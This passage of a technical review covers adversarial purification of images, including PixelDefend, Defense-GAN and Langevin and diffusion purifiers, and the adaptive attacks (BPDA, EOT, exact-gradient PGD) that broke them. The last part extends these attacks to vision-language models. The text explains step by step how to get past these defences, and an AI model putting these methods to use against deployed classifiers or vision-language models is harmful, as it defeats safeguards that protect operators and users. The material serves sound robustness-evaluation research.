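# Langevin purification of images under adaptive attack, from classifiers to vision-language models

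## Adversarial images, energy functions and the Langevin step

An attacker can change the output of a neural network that recognises images by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial purification is a family of defences that try to remove such alterations before the image reaches the network. A Langevin purifier does this by changing the image in many small, partly random steps towards images that a separately trained network scores as likely. Researchers have worked on Langevin purifiers and closely related methods since 2017, first for classifiers, which put one label on each image, and later for vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text.

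Suppose a website uses a classifier to sort photographs by subject. A user uploads a photograph of a ship after shifting its pixel values slightly so that the classifier would label it a frog, though a person would still see a ship. The site runs a purifier on every upload before classifying it. If the user did not know about the purifier, she tuned her changes to the classifier alone, and a fairly mild disturbance of the image might undo them. If she did know, she could have searched for changes that survive the purifier. The defence is of much use only if it works against a user who knows about the purifier, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about whether anyone has tested that case properly.

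### Perturbations, budgets and the standard attack

The adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the altered image and the original. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. For an image $x$ that a classifier $c$ labels correctly, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if $c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)$ and $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$, for a chosen norm and radius $\epsilon$. The radius is the attacker's budget. Without a budget, the attack would be pointless, since the attacker could replace an image of a ship with an image of a frog.

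Most tests use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 means eight of the original levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can move just as far at the same time. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can spread the change across the image or concentrate it in one place. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses the common settings of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has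 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. Spread evenly, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 moves each value by a little over two levels. Changing every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times as long, so accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable.

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes to an image small. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the small-norm setting is a very limited model of real threats. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail when larger ones are allowed.

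The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the usual benchmark with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $L$, a measure of how far the output $f(x)$ is from the correct label $y$. The PGD attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

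$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \mathcal{P}\Big(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{(i)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. PGD keeps only the signs and moves every value up or down by the same step $\alpha$, often 2/255. Among all moves of at most $\alpha$ per value, this is the one that raises the loss most, to a first approximation. The projection $\mathcal{P}$ then pulls back any value that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original, and the attacker repeats the whole thing, typically for tens or hundreds of steps. (The name is a little confusing, because the attack climbs. It descends on the loss with the sign reversed.)

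An undefended network is easy to fool. Doldo and colleagues fooled an ordinary ImageNet classifier in a median of three steps, using a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. Three steps of that size can move the original image by at most 3/255, which is less than the full budget.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) set out to protect in *Stochastic Security* had a clean accuracy of 95.3% and an accuracy of 0% under PGD at 8/255.

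True robust accuracy is practically impossible to compute because it requires checking every perturbation. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for these defences, notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack. An attack that finds a harmful perturbation proves that the image is not safe, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates robustness. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but according to the same paper these are often far below the real robustness.

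Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the upper bound PGD gives is fairly tight. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their experiments used plain networks, whose gradients an attacker can compute exactly. An attacker facing a purifier may have only an approximate or very noisy gradient, and the conjecture then gives no reason to expect the bound to be tight.

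### What the attacker knows

The defended system computes $f(T(x))$, where $f$ is the classifier and $T$ is the purifier. A defence-unaware attacker runs PGD on $L(f(x+\delta),y)$, the loss of the bare classifier, and submits the result to the defended system. An adaptive attacker runs PGD on $L(f(T(x+\delta)),y)$ instead. The two attackers can use the same budget and update rule, and differ only in the function whose gradient they take.

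*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may start again. Carlini and colleagues relate this to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They regard tests against attackers unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that gives no indication of how it will fare later. They allow the defender to keep secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn at the moment of use qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. The fresh noise that a Langevin purifier draws at every step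 is therefore an allowed secret, and the attacker may know the whole algorithm and both networks but cannot know the draws in advance.

The adaptive attacker has two practical problems. First, the randomness makes her gradient vary from run to run, which she can handle by averaging over several runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Second, the gradient has to pass through $T$, which may involve hundreds of network evaluations. She can compute this gradient exactly, or she can substitute a simpler function for $T$ when computing gradients (backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA), which takes less compute but can make the attack much weaker.

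### Energy and score

To move an image towards natural-looking ones, a purifier needs a measure of how natural an image looks. An energy-based model supplies one. A neural network $U$ takes an image and returns a single number, the energy, and the model assigns the image the probability density

$$p(x)=\frac{\exp(-U(x))}{Z},\qquad Z=\int \exp(-U(x))\,dx .$$

Lower energy means higher density. Because of the exponential, an image is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose energy is one unit higher. Dividing by the constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one, so $U$ can be nearly any network with a single output. Song and Kingma (2021) stress this freedom in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*.

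The price is that nobody can calculate $Z$. It is an integral over all possible images, and even a crude grid with ten settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would need $10^{3072}$ evaluations of the network. Purification gets around this by using only the slope of the log-density, which statisticians call the score:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x U(x) - \nabla_x \log Z = -\nabla_x U(x).$$

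$Z$ depends on the network's weights and is the same for every image, so its gradient with respect to the image is zero. The score therefore requires only the gradient of the network with respect to its input, which backpropagation computes. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) describes the score as an arrow towards regions of high density. For a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the arrow is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, which points back towards the mean and gets longer as $x$ moves further away.

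$Z$ matters again during training, because changing the network's weights changes $Z$. The usual remedy is to lower the energy of real photographs and raise the energy of images generated by the current model. Generating those images uses the same Langevin steps that are later used for purification.

### The Langevin step

One step takes the current image $x_k$ to

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\eta z_k ,$$

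where $\eta$ is a small step size and $z_k$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, one number for each colour value. The middle term moves the image downhill in energy. The last term shakes it. For purification, $x_0$ is the image that arrived, possibly attacked, and the purifier sends the image $x_K$ at the end of the chain to the classifier.

The two terms scale differently because independent random noise draws partly cancel. Over $K$ steps, a steady downhill push adds up in proportion to $K\eta^2$, while the noise spreads only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{K}$. Squaring $\eta$ in the first term keeps the two in balance as the steps get smaller. Hill and colleagues use $\eta=0.01$ on images scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 grey levels of noise per step. Ten steps of that noise alone would spread each value by roughly 8/255, which is the most the attacker is allowed to change it.

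The balance also depends on how steep the trained energy is. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) reports that the chain behaves like gradient descent when gradients are very large and like a random walk when they are very small. When Hill and colleagues varied the noise in their own model, too little gave oversaturated images and too much gave noisy ones, and realistic images appeared only in a narrow range between the two.

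One reason to expect a Langevin chain to remove an attack is that adversarial images should be unlikely, so moving towards likelier ones should undo the damage. The evidence for this is modest, since Hill and colleagues found that attacked images have only marginally higher energy than clean ones.

The better argument is that the chain gradually loses all trace of its starting image, including the perturbation. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero and $K$ grows without limit, the distribution of $x_K$ converges to $p$ under some regularity conditions, whatever the starting image was. To see the rate in a simple case, let the energy be $U=(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ for each colour value. Suppose one chain starts from the clean image and another from the attacked image, and both receive the same noise. Each step multiplies the gap between them by $1-\eta^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$ that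 factor is 0.995, so 61% of the perturbation is left after 100 steps and about 0.05% after 1,500.

If the energy function is a single bowl, the ship fades at the same rate as the perturbation. Every image drifts to the same place, so by the time the perturbation has gone, the picture has gone too. As Hill and colleagues recognise, the convergence theorem also implies that a fully converged chain would wander between classes and its end point would carry no information about the uploaded image.

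Their hope depends on a trained energy having many basins separated by high ground. A chain can mix thoroughly inside one basin long before it leaves, which physicists call metastability. If the basin contains pictures of this ship with small variations, mixing inside it scrambles the fine pattern of the perturbation and leaves a ship. This works only if the basins line up with the classes that the classifier distinguishes. Hill and colleagues report that they do, for energies whose long chains still produce realistic images, even though nobody trained the energy network and the classifier to match.

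This is a reasonable argument against an unaware attacker, whose perturbation is a fine pattern tuned to another network. But it doesn't rule out that an adaptive attacker could use a perturbation, still within the budget, that pushes the starting image out of its basin and into one where the classifier labels the image a frog. Only experiments can show whether such perturbations are common and whether an attacker can find them despite the noise.

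### Short chains and long chains

The number of steps matters enough that researchers treat short and long chains almost as separate methods. Hill and colleagues call chains of up to about 100 steps short-run and chains of about 1,000 or more long-run. A short-run chain stays near the image it started from, which preserves the content but, by the argument above, also preserves the perturbation. A long-run chain can approach the model's distribution, at least within a basin.

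The long-run chain therefore depends far more on the quality of the energy. Nijkamp and colleagues found that short chains had concealed a defect in the image energies other researchers had trained until then. Short runs produced convincing pictures, but long runs from the same networks drifted into oversaturated images that resembled nothing in the training data, because the networks assigned most of their probability to them. A long-run purifier built on such an energy would turn a clear photograph of a ship into an image that no classifier could recognize. Nijkamp and colleagues did train energies with realistic long-run samples, but found this much harder than getting good short-run ones.

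### Two relatives

Without its noise term, the Langevin step becomes energy descent, $x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\nabla U(x_k)$, which with suitable steps brings the image near a local minimum. The same input always gives the same output, so an adaptive attacker has no randomness to average away. The descent also lacks a theorem guaranteeing that the influence of the starting point fades. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, used noiseless updates with a network that estimates the score directly. They gave up the guarantee because these updates raised accuracy much faster than random ones, at a time when Langevin purifiers needed more than 1,000 steps. But they also found the noiseless procedure vulnerable to an attack that estimated gradients through all of it, and their full method adds Gaussian noise once, before the descent.

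Diffusion purification starts with a larger dose. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, take an attacked image $x_a$ and mix it with noise in a single operation,

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ increases. A pretrained diffusion model, a network that has learnt to remove noise at every level, then works back from $t^*$ to a clean image. Its steps resemble Langevin steps in that each follows a score and, in this version, adds a little fresh noise. But they follow a schedule with a fixed end, and the score changes with the noise level, whereas a Langevin chain applies one unchanging rule for as long as the user lets it run.

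The choice of $t^*$ plays the same role as chain length in Langevin purification. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike, or at least no less alike, as the noise increases. Too much noise also destroys the image's content, so they look for a $t^*$ just large enough to mask the perturbation.

### Where the purifier sits in a vision-language model

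*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses the term vision-language model, or VLM, for any model that connects images with language. CLIP, a widely used example, is a pair of encoders that turn images and sentences into vectors. It classifies an image by finding which of several sentences, such as "This is a photo of a ship", has the vector closest to the image's. A VLM that can hold a conversation usually has three parts. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, converts the image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's question as input and generates an answer.

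The purifier goes in front of the vision encoder. It takes in pixels and returns pixels, so the rest of the system can stay the same. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies defences as training-free if they leave the model's parameters unchanged, which is much of their appeal to someone who cannot afford to retrain a large model.

The attack carries over to vision-language models with a few changes. There may be no single correct label, so the attacker picks another loss, such as one that makes a sentence of her choice more probable. The images are also larger. A common encoder input of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, and each purification step takes correspondingly more computation. An attacker unaware of the defence backpropagates from the answer through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels that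 the encoder received. An adaptive attacker has to continue through every step of the purifier to reach the pixels she controls.

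## 2017–2018: the first generative purifiers and the attacks that broke them

The researchers who built the first generative purifiers thought an attacker would find it very hard to compute a gradient through them. They had tried the obvious method, and it had failed. Other researchers soon found that a rough approximation of the gradient was often enough for a successful attack.

### PixelDefend

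Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial images are improbable images. To test it they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the values before it in reading order. The probability of a whole image is then a product,

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

with no unknown constant $Z$ to get around. On CIFAR-10, images attacked with a budget of 8/255 had systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, although the PixelCNN had learnt from clean images only. Random noise of the same size lowered the probability too, yet it cost the classifier only five points of accuracy. So low probability can't be all that makes an image adversarial.

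The purifier looks for the most probable image near the one that arrived:

$$\max_{x'}\; p(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}} .$$

For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ to 16 levels, more than they expected an attacker to use. Finding the exact most probable image within that range is intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimiser lowered the probability from most starting points, so they used a greedy procedure. PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time, uses the PixelCNN to compute the probabilities of all 256 possible levels given the values already processed, and picks the most probable level within 16 of the original.

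An ordinary classifier with 92% clean accuracy fell to 0% under the strongest of five attacks at 8/255. Putting PixelDefend in front of it raised accuracy under attack to 46% and lowered clean accuracy to 85%. The 70% reported in the abstract, compared with 32% for the best earlier defence, came from combining PixelDefend with a classifier trained on attacked images.

All of these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, unrolling the decoding loop into one very deep network and running an iterative attack through it. The attack took about ten hours per hundred images, but the gradients vanished and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. The team also argued that because the classifier and the PixelCNN were trained separately, a perturbation that misleads the classifier is unlikely to be probable under the PixelCNN. They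 presented this as evidence, not proof, that such attacks are hard to find, and invited others to try.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, whose generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image. A GAN gives no probabilities. But the images that $G$ can produce form a sort of catalogue of plausible pictures, and the purifier replaces the incoming image with the nearest one in the catalogue:

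$$z^*=\arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2,\qquad T(x)=G(z^*).$$

It searches by gradient descent on $z$, in the main experiments with 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a 100-step search gave 70% clean accuracy with one start and 99.7% with twenty. More steps also improved clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack peaked at about 93% with 400 steps and fell to 91% with 1,600, because the generator had begun to reproduce parts of the perturbation. A Langevin chain, by contrast, loses its input as it runs.

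A one-step gradient attack reduced one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, but with Defense-GAN, it was 98.8% under the same attack. Across four classifiers and three attacks, the lowest MNIST accuracy with Defense-GAN was 91.6%. These were white-box tests, in which the attacker knew the classifier, the defence and its random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues credited the robustness to the descent loop, because attacking through it requires applying the chain rule across all 200 steps, which they called increasingly prohibitive.

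### Obfuscated gradients

Both arguments show only that one kind of attacker has trouble finding harmful perturbations, not that none exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives a name to defences whose design creates this trouble, and distinguishes three causes.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that draw random numbers, so each run computes a different function with a different gradient. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that repeatedly feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN do. Over 200 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to less than a billionth of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth at each step becomes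 almost 200 million times larger. A Langevin purifier can have both stochastic gradients and vanishing or exploding ones, because it runs a long chain of steps and adds fresh noise at each.

An evaluator can often spot hidden gradients from results that make no sense if the attack is working:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than an attacker with full access.
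- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that this list may miss some cases, but it does catch Defense-GAN. Samangouei and colleagues tested one classifier against a one-step attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. An attacker who had to train a substitute network reduced accuracy to 59% or 48%, depending on the substitute, while an attacker with full access and the same perturbation budget reduced it only to 88%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also point out that when Samangouei and colleagues allowed an iterative attack an unlimited $\ell_2$ perturbation on MNIST, it fooled even the weakest classifier on only 30% of the digits.

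### BPDA

For a purifier $T$ and a classifier $f$, the chain rule gives the gradient that an adaptive attacker wants:

$$\nabla_x L(f(T(x)),y)=J_T(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=T(x)} .$$

The second factor is easy to compute because it is an ordinary gradient of the classifier at the purified image. The difficult factor is $J_T$, the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. Backward-pass differentiable approximation replaces $J_T$ with the derivatives of a simpler function $h$ that behaves roughly like $T$. If $h$ is the identity, $h(x)=x$, the matrix drops out, and the attack runs as follows.

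1. Run the real purifier on the current attacked image to get $u=T(x+\delta)$.
2. Compute the loss $L(f(u),y)$ and backpropagate through the classifier only, to get $g=\nabla_u L(f(u),y)$.
3. Treat $g$ as if it were the gradient with respect to $x$, and take a PGD step: $\delta\leftarrow\mathcal{P}(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g))$.
4. Repeat, with more iterations than usual, since each step is slightly off.

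The identity substitute relies on the purifier's output staying close to its input, $T(x)\approx x$. This is a natural assumption because a purifier is meant to remove a small perturbation and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

A purifier that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 turns a pixel with value 99 into 96. Suppose that the loss rises with the purified value and that the classifier changes its answer at 112. The rounding function's derivative is zero except at the jumps, so an attack that uses the exact gradient never changes the pixel. BPDA uses the slope of the loss at the purified value of 96, which is positive, and so raises the input two levels at a time to 101, 103 and 105. The purifier rounds 105 to 112, and the attack succeeds with a change of six levels, within its budget of eight.

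The attacker needs the real purifier in step 1. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective.

### EOT

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a different problem, making a physical object that fools a classifier from any angle. An attack computed for one photograph tends to fail on another, so they averaged over randomly simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise while computing the attack. The classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

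A purifier's random draws can take the place of the camera angles. Write $T_r$ for the purifier run with random numbers $r$. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over $r$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(T_r(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f(T_r(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(T_{r_i}(x)),y).$$

At each PGD step, the attacker runs the purifier $n$ times with new random numbers each time, computes a gradient for each run (exactly or with BPDA), averages the gradients, and moves the image in the direction of the sign of the average.

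Suppose five runs give gradients of +1.1, −0.7, +0.3, −0.9 and +1.2 for one colour value. Two of them point the wrong way, but the average is +0.2, so the attacker raises the value. If the gradients are normally distributed with a true mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 40 runs gives the right sign 90% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 135 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and each run requires a full purification, so EOT needs a lot of computation when the purifier is slow.

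EOT has to draw new random transformations at every step of the attack. One defence of the period resized and padded the image at random. Its designers attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called averaging over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Their attack was weak because the perturbation had overfitted to the fixed set. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

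### What the attacks left standing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 with claims, but no proofs, of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of colour values | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
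| Cropping, compression, image quilting | Shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 ($\ell_2$ per pixel) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Random pruning of activations | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
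| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 ($\ell_2$ per pixel) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9% under BPDA with the identity. The attack did not need to differentiate through the PixelCNN, so the vanishing gradients and the ten hours of computing no longer protected the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also argue that a defence is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their 9% result is for PixelDefend with a PixelCNN++, a related model for which they had trained weights, rather than the original PixelCNN. They also found that PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust, although that combination was behind the 70%.

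In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) independently broke PixelDefend without backpropagation. Their attack shifts the image slightly along a random pattern of pluses and minuses, then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses from the whole defended system. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the gradient. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75%, measured in their standardised version of the original test, to below 10%. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured by a particular attack its "obscurity" to that attack, which for PixelDefend and the original attacks was more than 65 percentage points.

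Defense-GAN held out longer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first looked for images that the generator itself can produce, close to the original digit but misclassified:

$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets how much that counts. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, since it is already in the catalogue. The search always succeeded, and with less than one and a half times the distortion needed to fool an unprotected classifier. But the attack failed on the real Defense-GAN, whose imperfect search wandered off to a different image. The sloppiness of the purifier was protecting it.

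They then used BPDA, which left 55% accuracy (a 45% attack success rate, though an appendix gives 50%). The distortion budget was generous. On a 784-pixel digit, 0.0051 per pixel is an ordinary $\ell_2$ length of about 4, whereas fooling an unprotected classifier took 1.45 on average. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that Defense-GAN was robust on about half of all digits.

The 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) showed that nearly all of the 55% accuracy was due to a weakness in the attack. Its own attack returned to searching over $z$, but added a little random noise to $G(z)$ and averaged the loss over the noise, as in EOT, so that the image would stay misclassified even if the purifier's search ended at a slightly different point. Accuracy fell to 3% within the same budget, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues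 had recommended.

### Why BPDA can fail on a weak defence

This can happen because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. Suppose an image has two colour values and a purifier leaves the clean image unchanged but turns a perturbation $(d_1,d_2)$ into $(0.2d_1-0.4d_2,\;0.9d_2)$. The loss rises by 3 for each level added to the first purified value and by 1 for each level added to the second, and the label changes once the loss has risen by 5. The attacker may change each value by up to 8 levels.

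BPDA ignores the purifier's slopes and follows only the classifier's gradients. Both are positive, so BPDA raises both values by 8. The purifier turns this into a change of (−1.6, 7.2), and the loss rises by only 2.4. The exact gradient is (0.6, −0.3), so an exact attack raises the first value and lowers the second. After purification the change is (4.8, −7.2), the loss rises by 7.2, and the label flips. More BPDA steps would not have helped, because every step pushes toward the same corner, where both values are raised by 8. Yet the purifier's output never differs from its input by more than 9.6 levels, well within the 16 that PixelDefend allows, so by the usual standard the identity was a fair approximation of the purifier.

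When BPDA fails, the defence may be robust or the attack's gradient estimates may have been wrong, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers still tested Langevin purifiers mainly with BPDA and EOT. In 2026, Du and colleagues found that exact gradients exposed weaknesses that this test had missed.

### No standard attack

By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence tested it with an adaptive attack of their own, which almost none had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them using only known tools. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking what needed to change for their own.

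ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, resembles a purifier. It deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity and many restarts, but did not average gradients over the random deletions within each step. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack, ME-Net's accuracy was 35%. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced accuracy to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, the two figures were 50% and 32%. Under the stronger attack, this version did worse than the same network with adversarial training alone, which scores over 40%, because the designers had trained it against the weaker attack.

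Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether ME-Net's output stays close to its input, and on CIFAR-10 it often did not. The obvious fix was to use BPDA only for the reconstruction and exact gradients for the deletion, but this made the attack slightly weaker. An approximation that is better in theory doesn't always give a stronger attack, so the alternatives have to be tested. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning to each defence.

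Another of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged within each step of the attack and got 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier with no defence. They had become suspicious because, for one model, the designers' adaptive attack reportedly did hardly better than an attack unaware of the defence. Knowing the defence should nearly always help the attacker substantially, and when it doesn't, they consider a weak attack the more likely explanation.

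## 2019–2021: Langevin purifiers and the test they passed

BPDA with EOT was becoming the usual adaptive test for purifiers by the time researchers began running Langevin chains on attacked images. Two designs did well on this test. One ran 1,500 Langevin steps and kept 54.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified at 8/255, while the other ran ten steps with a score network and kept about 70%. In 2022 another team attacked the ten-step purifier with exact gradients and halved its accuracy. An exact-gradient attack on the 1,500-step chain did not appear until 2026.

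### Ten steps at test time

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained an energy network that takes a class label as well as an image. To classify an image, they computed its energy under each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and chose the label with the lowest energy. This classifier got only 49.6% of clean images right, which caps its robust accuracy. But even without training on attacked images, it was more accurate than the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues at attack budgets above 13 pixel levels.

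Before classifying, Du and Mordatch ran ten Langevin steps from the incoming image under each label. They kept every colour value within 0.03 of its starting point, or just under eight levels. Their attack was 20 steps of PGD on the energies of the unpurified image. They also tried PGD through the sampling steps and reported, in a single sentence, that it was less successful. An attack that accounts for the defence should be stronger, so this result suggests the gradients through the sampler were poor.

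Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, got a much better classifier by finding an energy inside an ordinary one. A classifier returns one number $f(x)[y]$ for each class $y$, and the class probabilities depend only on the differences between these numbers. Adding 5 to all ten of them changes no prediction. Grathwohl and colleagues put this spare freedom to use by defining

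$$U(x)=-\log\sum_y \exp\big(f(x)[y]\big),$$

so that raising all ten numbers together lowers the energy. They trained the network to classify images and to give real images low energy at the same time. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, had a clean accuracy of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type.

JEM uses the same network to purify and classify images. Grathwohl and colleagues ran zero, one or ten Langevin steps from the input and gave the attacker exact gradients through those steps, averaged over several runs. In principle, this was a stricter test than most purifiers got over the next few years. JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier even with no steps, and ten steps helped further, but at many perturbation sizes it was still less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. The team expected longer chains to improve robustness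 further but lacked the computing power to attack them.

The strict test turned out to be weak, even though it used exact gradients. Hill and colleagues later attacked both models with plain PGD on the classifier alone and found this as strong as the original attacks through the Langevin chain, or much stronger. They suspect that second derivatives weakened the original attacks. A Langevin step contains a gradient of the energy network, so an attacker who differentiates the step must take a gradient of a gradient.

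Their comparison also shows that ten steps achieved little. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under this defence-unaware attack at 8/255, both in percent.

| Energy model | No purifier | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional energy (2019) | 47.1 / 32.2 | 48.9 / 36.7 | 48.7 / 37.5 |
| JEM (2019) | 92.8 / 9.3 | 90.9 / 12.6 | 75.5 / 23.8 |
| *Stochastic Security* (2020) | 95.3 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 78.9 |

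Most of the robustness of the two older models was already present in the classifier before purification. With ten Langevin steps, the energy from *Stochastic Security* protected its classifier no better than the older models did. With 1,500 steps, it undid most of the damage from the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

### Training an energy for long chains

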